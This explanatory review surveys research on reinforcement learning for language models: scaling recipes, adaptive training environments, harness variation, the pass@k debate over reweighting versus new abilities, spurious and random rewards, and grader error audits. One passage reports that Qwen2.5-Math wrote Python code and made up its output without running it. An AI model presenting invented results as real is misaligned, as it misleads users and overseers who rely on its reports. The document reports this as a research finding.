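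Starting from a basic recipe similar to GRPO, the researchers found two changes that raised the ceiling a lot. The first was to do the calculations for the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers. The software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the weights compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the ratio *r* used in the update. The higher precision reduced this mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent.

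The second was a method called CISPO, which caps that ratio but, unlike the clipping in GRPO and DAPO, lets the token keep contributing to the update. It reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO's rule. Two ways of handling uninformative tasks also raised the ceiling. One left unanimous groups out of the calculation, and the other permanently dropped any problem the model had solved in at least 90 per cent of its attempts.

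The choice of asynchronous set-up mainly affected speed. The faster version reached a similar performance ceiling with less computation. It sent new weights to the generating GPUs in the middle of a response, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Super. Khatri and colleagues got the best results when they let the training GPUs run up to eight steps ahead of the generating ones, whereas NVIDIA allowed only one step.

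Some choices that matter in theory made little difference. Results were similar whether the researchers divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, by the whole batch's, or not at all, as in Dr. GRPO. They were also similar with 8, 16, 24 or 32 rollouts per problem, as long as the total number of rollouts stayed the same.

The researchers also combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and then undid them one at a time. Most of these runs reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in speed, so it was less clear which choices affect the ceiling and which affect speed. Going back to DAPO's clipping rule lowered the steepness from 2.01 to 1.77 but left the ceiling about the same. The 32-bit calculation, which added nine points in the basic recipe, made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model. A likely reason is that several of the changes protect against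 the same instability, so the recipe can do without any one of them. A developer therefore can't predict how well a combined recipe will work by adding up gains measured separately. Small differences may also be due to chance, since the fitted ceiling varied by about two percentage points either way across three identical runs.

The formula also assumes a fixed model and fixed training data. Scout outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The 1,000 test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and progress on them didn't always carry over to other benchmarks. With small batches, scores on those benchmarks stopped improving while the pass rate on the test problems was still rising. Once a model is near its ceiling, more passes through the same collection improve it little, so developers look to new environments.

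### Environments that get harder as the model improves

For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 environments by hand. Each is a program that can generate unlimited problems and check the answers. In one, the model sorts a list of numbers. In others, it solves Sudoku puzzles or finds a route that visits every point in a network once. The program often doesn't need to know how to solve the problems it generates. For example, it can make a Sudoku by hiding cells in a completed grid, then check an answer against the rules of the puzzle.

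Every environment has numbered difficulty levels. In the sorting environment, for instance, a higher level means a longer list. Training starts at level 0. When the model gets at least 90 per cent of its attempts right at the current top level, the program adds the next level. Once the range becomes too wide, it drops the lowest level. This keeps most problems at a difficulty where some rollouts pass and others fail.

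To test the rule, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on sorting and on multiplication, with either adaptive or fixed difficulty. When the fixed range covered only levels 0 and 1, the model soon mastered every problem, so all attempts in each group got the same result and learning stopped. When the range ran from 0 to 100, few problems were at a useful difficulty and the model learned slowly. A fixed range of 0 to 20 had an unfair advantage because the test problems came from the same range, but adaptive difficulty did as well or better.

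Finding a good fixed difficulty range by trial and error is feasible for one environment but impractical for hundreds. In a run on 256 environments, the highest difficulty level the model reached after 400 steps varied from 0 to 12. A fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment included all those levels, but it gave worse results than adaptive difficulty for all four models that Zeng and colleagues tried.

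Their best-known result comes from further training ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that NVIDIA researchers had already trained on about 136,000 problems for more than 20,000 GPU-hours, until it had almost stopped improving. Training it on the 400 environments for another 1,100 GPU-hours raised its average score on six mathematics, coding and logic benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training for 3,600 GPU-hours raised the score by only 0.49 points.

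This comparison shows that new problems helped more than further practice on old ones. It doesn't show why, because the new training differed in its subjects, number of environments and adaptive difficulty all at once. The old dataset was also at a disadvantage, because the model had already learned most of what it could from it. A second comparison was fairer because it started from a model with no previous reinforcement learning on reasoning. With identical training settings, the model scored about two points higher after training on the 400 environments than after training on 103,000 mathematics problems.

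Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* that the order of difficulty matters less than these results might suggest. In each run, they trained Qwen3-8B on 3,036 programming problems of a single difficulty. Easy problems produced the fastest early gains. Medium problems gave equal or better results overall and did better on harder test problems. The model rarely solved the hard problems, so it learned slowly from them.

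The usual curriculum, from easy to hard, also did relatively poorly on harder test problems. Sancaktar and colleagues suspect that early training on easy problems reduces the variety of a model's answers before it reaches the hard ones. Starting with medium problems and moving to easier ones gave more balanced results. The adaptive environments also start with the easiest problems, but they move on from each level soon after the model masters it. This may limit the harm, though neither experiment tested that directly.

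Sancaktar and colleagues also built 1,012 chains, each with a hard problem and two easier versions of it. Training on the chains helped the model solve medium and hard problems in the training set, but its benchmark scores barely differed from those after training on unrelated problems of the same difficulty.

### More environments or more data?

Zeng and colleagues tried using language models to write environments, but found it hard to maintain quality without human help. In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) automated the work for tasks that involve tools and databases, producing 1,978 environments. They trained models on 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and all 1,978 of them. The average score on four groups of test tasks rose from 18.4 per cent with no environments to 38.5 per cent with all of them. The gains were largest up to 500 environments and smaller after that.

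About half of the average gain came from one of the four groups, web search, where the score rose from 7 to 47 per cent. The 18.4 per cent also matches the score of the untrained Qwen3-8B. In the project's main training, the model imitated 40,000 rollouts by a stronger model before it began reinforcement learning. If the comparison used the same procedure, the gain over the untrained model includes the effect of imitation. Dong and colleagues also don't report the number of tasks at each step of the comparison, so runs with more environments may also have had more tasks.

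They also tried targeting new tasks at the model's weaknesses. After training, an agent examined the model's failures, identified the environments where the model was weakest and gave instructions for generating new tasks there. Two rounds of this raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on a set of database tasks from 29.5 to 38.1 per cent, with most of the gain in the first round. They didn't compare this with the same amount of extra training on untargeted tasks, so part of the gain may come from training for longer.

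In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 85 environments with tools for areas such as travel, finance and office work, and measured the effect of each training stage separately. On a multi-turn test of tool use, Qwen3-4B scored 33.5 per cent before training, 44.3 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, and 48.5 per cent after reinforcement learning was added. Most of the combined gain therefore came from imitation, in the supervised stage. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 41.4 per cent.

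Xu and colleagues also trained on random subsets of 50 and 75 environments. Scores rose with each increase, and they rose more from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85. The researchers take this as a sign of diminishing returns, but the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so a constant gain per environment would also produce this pattern.

Their comparison with two rival collections is more informative. It gives average scores over four benchmarks for the same models after training on each collection:

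| Collection | Environments | Training tasks | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0 | 0 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 25.5 | 28.7 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 29.6 | 32.7 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 30.8 | 33.4 |

The collection with the most environments gave the worst results, and the larger model did slightly worse after training on it than before. The number of environments is not enough to predict what a model will learn. These results don't prove that EnvFactory's environments are better, because each team also used its own training method. EnvFactory's lead over EnvScaler is also small, and on multi-turn tool use the 8-billion-weight model trained on EnvScaler scored higher, at 51.9 per cent against 49.0 for the one trained on EnvFactory.

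To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, Sancaktar and colleagues trained two models on 20,000 programming problems each. One model's problems were all of the same type, which gives examples of inputs and outputs and asks for the function that connects them. The other model trained on 5,000 problems of that type and 5,000 of each of three others: finding an input that produces a given output, finding the output of a given input, and finding an input that makes a program fail its test.

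The mixed training gave clearly better results on mathematics benchmarks, which neither model had trained for. On a programming benchmark, the mixed model was slightly less likely to succeed on one attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. In a separate experiment, Sancaktar and colleagues compared training on 25,000 and on 81,000 real programming problems. Performance levelled off early in both runs, and the larger set brought no proportional gain.

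Zeng and colleagues got a similar result with a different method. They set aside 50 environments for testing and trained models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 others, using the same settings each time. Each larger collection included the smaller ones. All four models did better on the test environments as the collection grew. A shortage of problems can't explain this, because a single environment can generate as many as the training needs.

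These two experiments are good evidence that variety itself helps, at least for reasoning and programming, but they don't show what kind of variety matters. A larger collection is more likely to include something similar to a test environment, so a developer who knows what the model will be used for might do as well with a few well-chosen environments. Zeng and colleagues also used only one collection of each size, and training on a different single environment might have produced better or worse results.

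### Training in many harnesses

In all these experiments the researchers varied the tasks. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, kept the tasks the same and varied the harness. They divided it into five components and made three versions of each:

| Component | Basic version | First variant | Second variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | plain rules | the same rules inside a product description | the same rules inside a story with roles |
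| Tools | descriptive names | similar names, plus tools that do nothing | meaningless names, plus tools that do nothing |
| Tool results | unchanged | with details about the server added | with structured technical details added |
| Context | full history | summary and the last five turns | summary in a separate file and the last three turns |
| Workflow | no fixed procedure | plan before acting | plan, then check progress every three steps |

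This gives 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses, of which the researchers used 18 for training. They chose the 18 so that each version appeared six times and each pair of versions from two different components appeared together twice. Eighteen is the smallest number that lets every pair appear equally often. Any two components have nine such pairs, so the number of harnesses must be a multiple of nine, and a result from the theory of experimental design requires at least 11 for five components with three versions each.

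The models trained on 13,500 office-style tasks that involve working with files, and each task appeared in two of the 18 harnesses. Other models had the same amount of training in the basic harness only. Bai and colleagues then tested all of them on three benchmarks, using 18 combinations that hadn't appeared in training as well as Anthropic's Claude Code. Qwen3-4B averaged 21.9 per cent before training. After training with GRPO, it averaged 39.0 per cent if it had trained in many harnesses and 29.8 per cent if it had trained in one. With PPO the difference was smaller, 36.9 against 33.9 per cent. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, gained about 5.5 points from the varied training with either method.

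Testing on new combinations is not very demanding, since the model has already been trained with every version of every component. Claude Code is a harder test because its design lies outside the 243 combinations. On one of the three benchmarks, a set of professional tasks, the untrained 4-billion-weight model solved 6.8 per cent of the tasks in Claude Code. It solved 5.8 per cent after GRPO in one harness and 14.8 per cent after training in many. Single-harness training had raised its score on the same benchmark in the new combinations from 7.2 to 10.2 per cent. The one-point drop in Claude Code could be chance, and on the other two benchmarks single-harness training improved the model's results there too.

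The headline comparison also overstates the benefit of training in many harnesses, because the basic harness was a poor one to train in. Bai and colleagues repeated the single-harness training in three others, and all three gave better results. The best of them combined extra technical details, dummy tools, a short memory and a compulsory plan. A model trained only in that harness averaged 36.1 per cent in Claude Code, close to the 37.2 per cent for training in all 18. Across both kinds of test, the advantage of training in many harnesses falls from 9.2 points over the basic harness to about 3 over this one. Some of the apparent benefit of variety may therefore come from training in a more awkward harness.

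Every run used the same number of rollouts, so more data can't explain the remaining advantage. Training on three harnesses that together contained every version of every component gave most of the improvement, and training on 18 gave more. But training on all 243 gave worse results than training on the 18, even though the 243 included the combinations used for testing. With the number of rollouts fixed, the model got much less practice on each of the 243. A random set of 18 also did worse than the balanced set of 18. Bai and colleagues averaged each score over three rounds of testing. This doesn't show how much a second training run would have differed, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

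### Fitting a model and a harness to each other

A developer that makes both a model and a harness could fit them to each other by training the model in that harness and adapting the harness to the model's habits. Bai and colleagues' results suggest that this specialisation would not hurt performance in the developer's own product, but would hurt it for customers who use the model in another harness. On one benchmark, Qwen3-30B scored 59.8 per cent in the basic harness after training only there, and 59.6 per cent after training in 18 harnesses. In the new combinations, the version trained only in the basic harness scored 48.1 per cent, and the version trained in 18 scored 58.6 per cent.

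This gives laboratories a reason to fit the two together, and Prime Intellect's library lets them do it by using a finished product, such as OpenAI's Codex, as the training harness. Neither point is evidence that any particular laboratory trains its models this way.

The harness can also greatly change the same model's score. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent in a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

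The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other models. The 99.9 per cent may better reflect what a customer would get from Astra with OpenAI's own features. A reader who saw only one figure could badly misjudge the model. Someone who compared the higher figure with another model's score in the standard harness could also mistake the effect of a different harness for progress in models.

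The two scores don't show whether Astra had been fitted to those features, because better context management might help any model on long puzzles. Testing this would require running other companies' models with OpenAI's features and Astra with theirs. If Astra gained far more from OpenAI's features than the other models did, that would suggest a fit between the two, whereas similar gains for every model would mean the features were good in general.

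### From small open models to frontier training

Some of these findings should apply to models of any size. For example, unanimous groups waste computation when training large models as well as small ones. The size of a gain is much less likely to carry over from small models to large ones.

Even within these experiments, a smaller model's results did not always predict a larger one's. The 32-bit calculation made little difference to Khatri and colleagues' smaller model in the full recipe, but it improved Scout. Training on AWM's 526 environments slightly helped Qwen3-4B and slightly harmed Qwen3-8B. Varying the harnesses helped the larger Qwen model less than the smaller one with GRPO, but more with PPO.

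Small models also have more basic things to learn. Dong and colleagues tested models on a benchmark of work with real tools and databases, where the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 2.4 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 53.1 per cent. They suggest that the first few hundred environments helped their model so much because those environments taught it important patterns of interaction it lacked. A frontier model probably knows most of those patterns already, so its gains might start where the small model's levelled off, or depend on much harder environments.

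The experiments on compute come closer to frontier training in scale. Khatri and colleagues' longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, and used newer processors. But the model answered each problem in a single response, with no tools. They leave multi-turn tasks to future work, so it is still unclear whether the same curve describes an agent that works for hours on a software project.

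Another difference is that Dong and colleagues could start from a stronger model's rollouts, but a laboratory training the strongest model available has no stronger one to imitate. It has to rely on people's demonstrations, its own models' successful rollouts or reinforcement learning alone, which gave Xu and colleagues smaller and less stable gains.

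## Experiments on what the training adds to the model

A laboratory with no stronger model to imitate would like reinforcement learning to teach its best model new abilities, but researchers disagree about whether RLVR does this. Some think it mainly makes the model more likely to use reasoning that it could already produce. Others think that enough training lets the model solve problems it could not solve before. A higher score on a test with one attempt per problem fits both views, so the experiments give each model many attempts.

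### Pass@k, with an example

Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

and a model's score on a test is the average over its problems. Suppose a test has eight ordinary problems and two hard ones. Before training, an invented model solves each ordinary problem in 30 per cent of attempts and each hard one in 0.5 per cent. Training raises the first figure to 80 per cent but lowers the second to 0.001 per cent, because the approach it favours rarely works on the hard problems.

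| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.1% | 78.7% | 87.9% | 99.9% |
| After training | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.2% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model does far better. With 1,000, the untrained model solves nearly everything, while the trained one usually misses both hard problems. The trained model would still almost certainly solve each of them in a million attempts, so pass@*k* measures how many problems a model solves within a given number of attempts, not an absolute limit on what it can do.

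### The case for reweighting

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the first strong case for reweighting. It compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. Most of the trained models came from other teams. They included versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. In each comparison, both models received the same prompt, without worked examples.

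The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the untrained 32-billion-weight model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In the researchers' own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 fell.

A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level word problems that the models could solve. The untrained model produced at least one sound argument for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The researchers found the same crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

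They also tested whether the trained model lost coverage simply because its answers were less varied. Sampling its tokens more randomly, until its output was as varied as the untrained model's, recovered only part of the lost coverage. The untrained model also assigned the trained model's responses about the same probability as its own likelier responses, but they checked this on only two problems.

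By contrast, a Qwen model fine-tuned on responses from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than it did before the fine-tuning at every number of attempts. Pass@*k* can therefore detect an expansion in the set of problems a model can solve.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also supports reweighting, at least for short training. The researchers took 29 word problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 randomly sampled attempts. A single sampled attempt succeeded 23.5 per cent of the time, so the problems were not far out of reach. In a longer run, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent under lenient scoring. The researchers consider this a modest gain in reasoning, in addition to a larger gain in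 formatting.

### The case for expansion

The main opposing evidence comes from *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a study of unusually long training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that prolonged training can widen coverage, with the largest gains where the starting model solved few problems. Zeng and colleagues later tested their 400 environments with ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model from the same project.

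Such long runs need measures to keep training stable. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a separate report on prolonged training of a model with 1.5 billion weights, describes some of these, including discarding unanimous groups and periodically replacing the reference model with a newer version. The report gives gains of 14.7 per cent in mathematics and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles, but these don't show whether the model solved problems that it could never solve before.

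The best reply to Yue and colleagues is that they tested fairly short training on subjects the models already knew well. Longer training could matter because each update reinforces only what the current model produces, but also changes what the model will produce next. Suppose a hard problem takes three steps to solve, and the untrained model gets each step right 1 per cent of the time. It will then find the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 50 per cent, the model will solve the hard problem in one attempt out of eight, and can then learn from that problem directly.

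Yue and colleagues can answer that coverage kept falling during their own training run, so more of the same training might reduce it further. They leave open whether larger-scale training could eventually surpass the untrained model. They also suggest that multi-turn work with an environment might provide experience that single-answer mathematics problems don't.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tried to reconcile the two sides by controlling a model's pretraining data. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had included little of the task and the training problems were at the limit of the model's ability. On tasks the model could already solve, the version without reinforcement learning solved just as many problems when given many attempts. If this holds for large models, studies of familiar mathematics and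 studies of unfamiliar puzzles should reach opposite conclusions.

### Gains and losses in the same models

Cheng and colleagues found both results in a single experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems. Each run produced about 1.6 million rollouts over 200 steps. The researchers then drew 1,024 responses to every test problem from each model before and after training. The table gives both sets of percentages.

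| Test | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@1024 | Gemma pass@1 | Gemma pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
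| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7 → 46.0 | 100.0 → 97.5 | 39.0 → 38.6 | 97.0 → 97.5 |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

Five of the six mathematics comparisons show the pattern that Yue and colleagues found, with higher pass@1 and lower pass@1024. Qwen on AIME 2025 is the exception.

The AIME results depend on very few problems, however, because each year's test has only 30. Qwen's coverage of the 2024 test fell because of two problems. Before training, it solved one of them three times and the other once in 1,024 attempts, and after training it solved neither. A model that solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts on average will fail every attempt in 37 per cent of such samples. The rise on the 2025 test also came from two problems, one of which the trained model solved only once. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test with four options, so random guessing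 would cover 99 per cent of its questions within 16 attempts.

BoxNet is more informative. In each of its 100 problems, the model must plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets, sometimes through a required intermediate square. Neither model had practised such problems in this training, yet Qwen's coverage rose from 34 to 51 per cent. Adding 5,000 programming problems to its training data raised coverage to 67 per cent. Gemma solved 14 more problems than before, but its pass@1 fell because it became less reliable on the 16 it could already solve.

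On one BoxNet problem, the untrained Gemma failed all 1,024 attempts, while the trained version succeeded in 749 (73 per cent). The untrained model's true pass rate was probably below 0.29 per cent, but it may not have been zero. Training may therefore have made a very rare behaviour common instead of creating a new one, though for someone using the model the result is much the same as a new ability.

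Losses can be just as large. One CodeContests problem requires summing the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers, which takes too long unless the program uses a shortcut such as sorting the list first. The untrained Qwen solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics and programming, every program it wrote for this problem ran out of time. On another problem, successes rose from none to 74.

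### Effects on other kinds of work

Cheng and colleagues also tested how mathematics training affected performance on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. Qwen improved on eight and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. The two models' scores sometimes changed in opposite directions on the same benchmark. On a test of tool use, for example, Qwen's score fell from 30.9 to 22.7 per cent, while Gemma's rose from 43.3 to 52.6 per cent.

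One item in that test asks for five facts about axolotls. The untrained Qwen made one correct tool call. The trained version failed because its tool use had become less disciplined, not because it had lost knowledge about axolotls. It made the same call, then wrote an imaginary continuation of the conversation and repeated the call, so the grader rejected its response.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned both models on 40,000 solutions written by a larger Qwen model. This raised Qwen's AIME 2024 score from 14.3 to 63.0 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it to only 33.1 per cent in the same set of tests. But fine-tuning did more damage than reinforcement learning on the 14 other benchmarks, where Qwen got worse on ten and Gemma on all of them. Gemma may have been affected more because the solutions came from a model in Qwen's family and were less like Gemma's own output.

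### Are the strategies new?

Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies Qwen used before and after mathematics training. They took 240 questions from six benchmarks and drew 16 responses per question from each version. A language model described the method in each response and then grouped the descriptions, which were not labeled by version. Two responses counted as the same strategy if they differed only in notation or arithmetic, but a search through all cases and a simplifying formula counted as different strategies.

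The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the untrained model's responses used three methods, and half of the responses used binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. All 16 of the trained model's responses used binary search, which is what reweighting would produce.

Of the trained model's 3,840 responses, 487 (12.7 per cent) used a strategy that appeared in none of the untrained model's 16 responses to the same question. On one programming question, the untrained model always compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search.

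A strategy that is missing from the untrained model's 16 responses may not be new. If the model uses a strategy 5 per cent of the time, the chance of not seeing it in 16 responses is 0.95^16, or about 44 per cent. Even a strategy that it uses 17 per cent of the time will be missing from about one set of 16 responses in 20. Some of the 12.7 per cent must therefore come from chance, and comparing two sets of 16 responses from the untrained model would show how much. The binary search example is still good evidence of a large change in frequency, since 11 uses in 16 responses would be very unlikely if the rate were 17 per cent.

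Cheng and colleagues explain these changes with a mathematical model in which the language model picks a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. Training favours strategies that work on the training problems. A test problem becomes easier if it needs one of those strategies and harder if it needs one that training has suppressed. At *N* attempts, coverage depends most on problems with a success rate near 1/*N*, where a small change can decide whether any attempt succeeds. Coverage can therefore grow without new strategies, but the mathematical model can't rule out that training also creates some, because it assumes a fixed list.

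### When random rewards work

If training mostly brings out what a model can already do, it might need very little information from the grader. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by replacing the grader. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with GRPO and five different rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of a 500-problem mathematics test.

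| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from it. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse when trained with rewards unrelated to correctness. Shao and colleagues also retested two published methods that train with few or no correct labels, which worked on Qwen models but often failed on others.

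Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math already wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its responses and made up the output, although it had no way to run the code. Responses with code were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent or less for those without it. Training with each of the misleading rewards raised the share of responses with code to about 90 per cent or more.

The researchers then made the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent. The same opening cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. When the researchers rewarded boxed answers only in responses without Python, the boxed-answer reward stopped helping Qwen. The reward for wrong answers still helped, so the habit of using Python can't explain all the gains. Some of those wrong answers may have been close enough to correct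 that the reward reinforced mostly sound reasoning.

Why random rewards would strengthen any habit is harder to explain, because random advantages should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, which leaves likely tokens more room to gain probability than unlikely ones and so could favour whatever the model already does often. Their runs without clipping did not reproduce the steady gain, and a February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* names clipping as the cause.

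Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree. In their runs with the same model and random rewards, accuracy often improved without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and they calculated that its contribution to the update was at least 17 times smaller than the unclipped part. But that calculation compares only sizes. With random rewards, the unclipped part averages out to zero, so a much smaller effect that always favours likely tokens could still accumulate. Their experiments are stronger evidence than the calculation, although results without clipping varied greatly between runs in both studies.

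Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems in its pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested random and inverted rewards and attributed the unreliable results to this contamination. On this account, training makes the model more likely to recall answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that particular layers switch Qwen models from reasoning to recall.

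Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't fully explain why random rewards help, because they also helped QwQ-32B and a Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output. In an unclipped run, the Llama model's score rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, then collapsed. They think stronger models benefit more because most of their rollouts are already correct. But they also say that the Llama model's predecessors were contaminated with the same test, so this result doesn't rule out contamination. They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent gain and sometimes did harm.

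A Qwen model's improvement on a familiar mathematics test is poor evidence that it learned anything from the grader. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data. On that test, the misleading and weaker rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. With correct rewards, the model also used code more at first, then less as its reasoning in ordinary language improved. This suggests that accurate grading can do more than bring out a habit the model already had.

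### What reinforcement learning adds after imitation

*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) presents an environment built to measure what reinforcement learning adds after a model has been fine-tuned on examples. Each of its 1,877 tasks shows the model the settings and logs of a faulty training job on GPUs. The model must name the fault, calculate quantities such as the real batch size, and correct the settings. A program checks each part and gives partial credit.

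In an early version, information stored with the prompts revealed the answers, and a simple keyword search scored 100 per cent. After repairs, the same search scored 29.6 per cent. The researchers also held back 241 tasks with unfamiliar wording and variations until the final test.

Sagtani and Garg had planned to compare fine-tuning with GRPO, but they changed the question after a short pilot with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Fine-tuning on 1,200 correct answers raised the average score on the hard tasks from 31.1 to 78.5 per cent, while 15 steps of GRPO left it at 31.4. Before the full run, they wrote down a plan to test what GRPO adds after fine-tuning, including how they would describe a small or absent effect.

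| Average score | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then GRPO | GRPO only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 30.9% | 82.8% | 83.0% | 32.5% |
| Unfamiliar variations | 34.0% | 85.5% | 85.8% | 37.0% |

GRPO added 0.22 points on the kinds of hard task where they expected it to help (95 per cent confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51), so there may have been no gain. It added 0.33 points on the same kinds of task among the unfamiliar variations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.68). These intervals account for the choice of test tasks, but not for how much a second training run might differ. With one run per method, a gain of a third of a point is very weak evidence that GRPO helps.

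Sagtani and Garg suggest that fine-tuning left too little variation for GRPO to use. The fine-tuned model's three attempts all earned the same score on 95 of the 160 hard tasks it hadn't fully solved. In training, identical scores would leave GRPO nothing to compare. The explanation is plausible but untested, and scores would differ more often across eight training rollouts than across three test attempts.

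The result also reflects conditions that favoured imitation. The examples came from the program that generated the tasks, so they were always correct, whereas human demonstrations can be expensive and contain errors. GRPO ran for 60 steps, each with 16 tasks and eight rollouts per task, for a total of 7,680 rollouts. R1-Zero had nearly 700 times as many. In Xu and colleagues' tool-use environments, the same second stage added about four points. The GPU experiment does show that comparing a finished model only with its untrained version can be misleading, because nearly all of the 51.8-point improvement on the unfamiliar variations came from the examples.

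### What a decisive test would control for

An experiment that could settle the dispute would need problems that the untrained model can't have seen and can't solve by guessing. Newly generated puzzles with long, exact answers would work, as would programming tasks with thorough tests. The researchers would fix a large number of attempts in advance. If the model failed all 10,000 attempts at a problem, that would put its pass rate below about 0.03 per cent, compared with about 0.3 per cent for 1,024 failed attempts. A second set of responses from the untrained model would show how many apparently new solutions turn up by chance.

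They would also train copies of the same model in other ways, using the same amount of computation. One copy would get random rewards, a control that the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends, and another would get rewards for format alone. Others would imitate the model's own successful rollouts or correct demonstrations. If only the copy with correct rewards solved problems that the untrained model had always failed, the grader's information would be the most likely cause.

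These experiments would have to cover several model families, because results from Qwen often don't hold for Llama or OLMo. They would also need several runs per method, because small gains can come from chance. Some runs would need to be very long, because a failure to find new abilities in shorter runs wouldn't test the claim about prolonged training.

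## Audits of graders: how often they are wrong

An experiment that compares correct rewards with random ones assumes that the grader's verdicts are correct. An audit tests that assumption. The auditor collects outputs, determines which are correct using a stronger check, such as a larger set of tests or a panel of engineers, and counts how often the grader's verdicts differ.

### Counting the errors

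Suppose a model answers 1,000 mathematics questions and gets 600 right:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 540 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 4 | 396 |

The grader rejects 60 of the 600 correct answers, a false-negative rate of 10 per cent. It accepts 4 of the 400 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. An auditor who examined only the 456 rejected answers would find that 13 per cent of them were correct. If a better model got 900 of the 1,000 questions right and the grader's error rates stayed the same, 90 of its 189 rejections (48 per cent) would be of correct answers. The share of rejections that are wrong therefore depends on the model as well as the grader.

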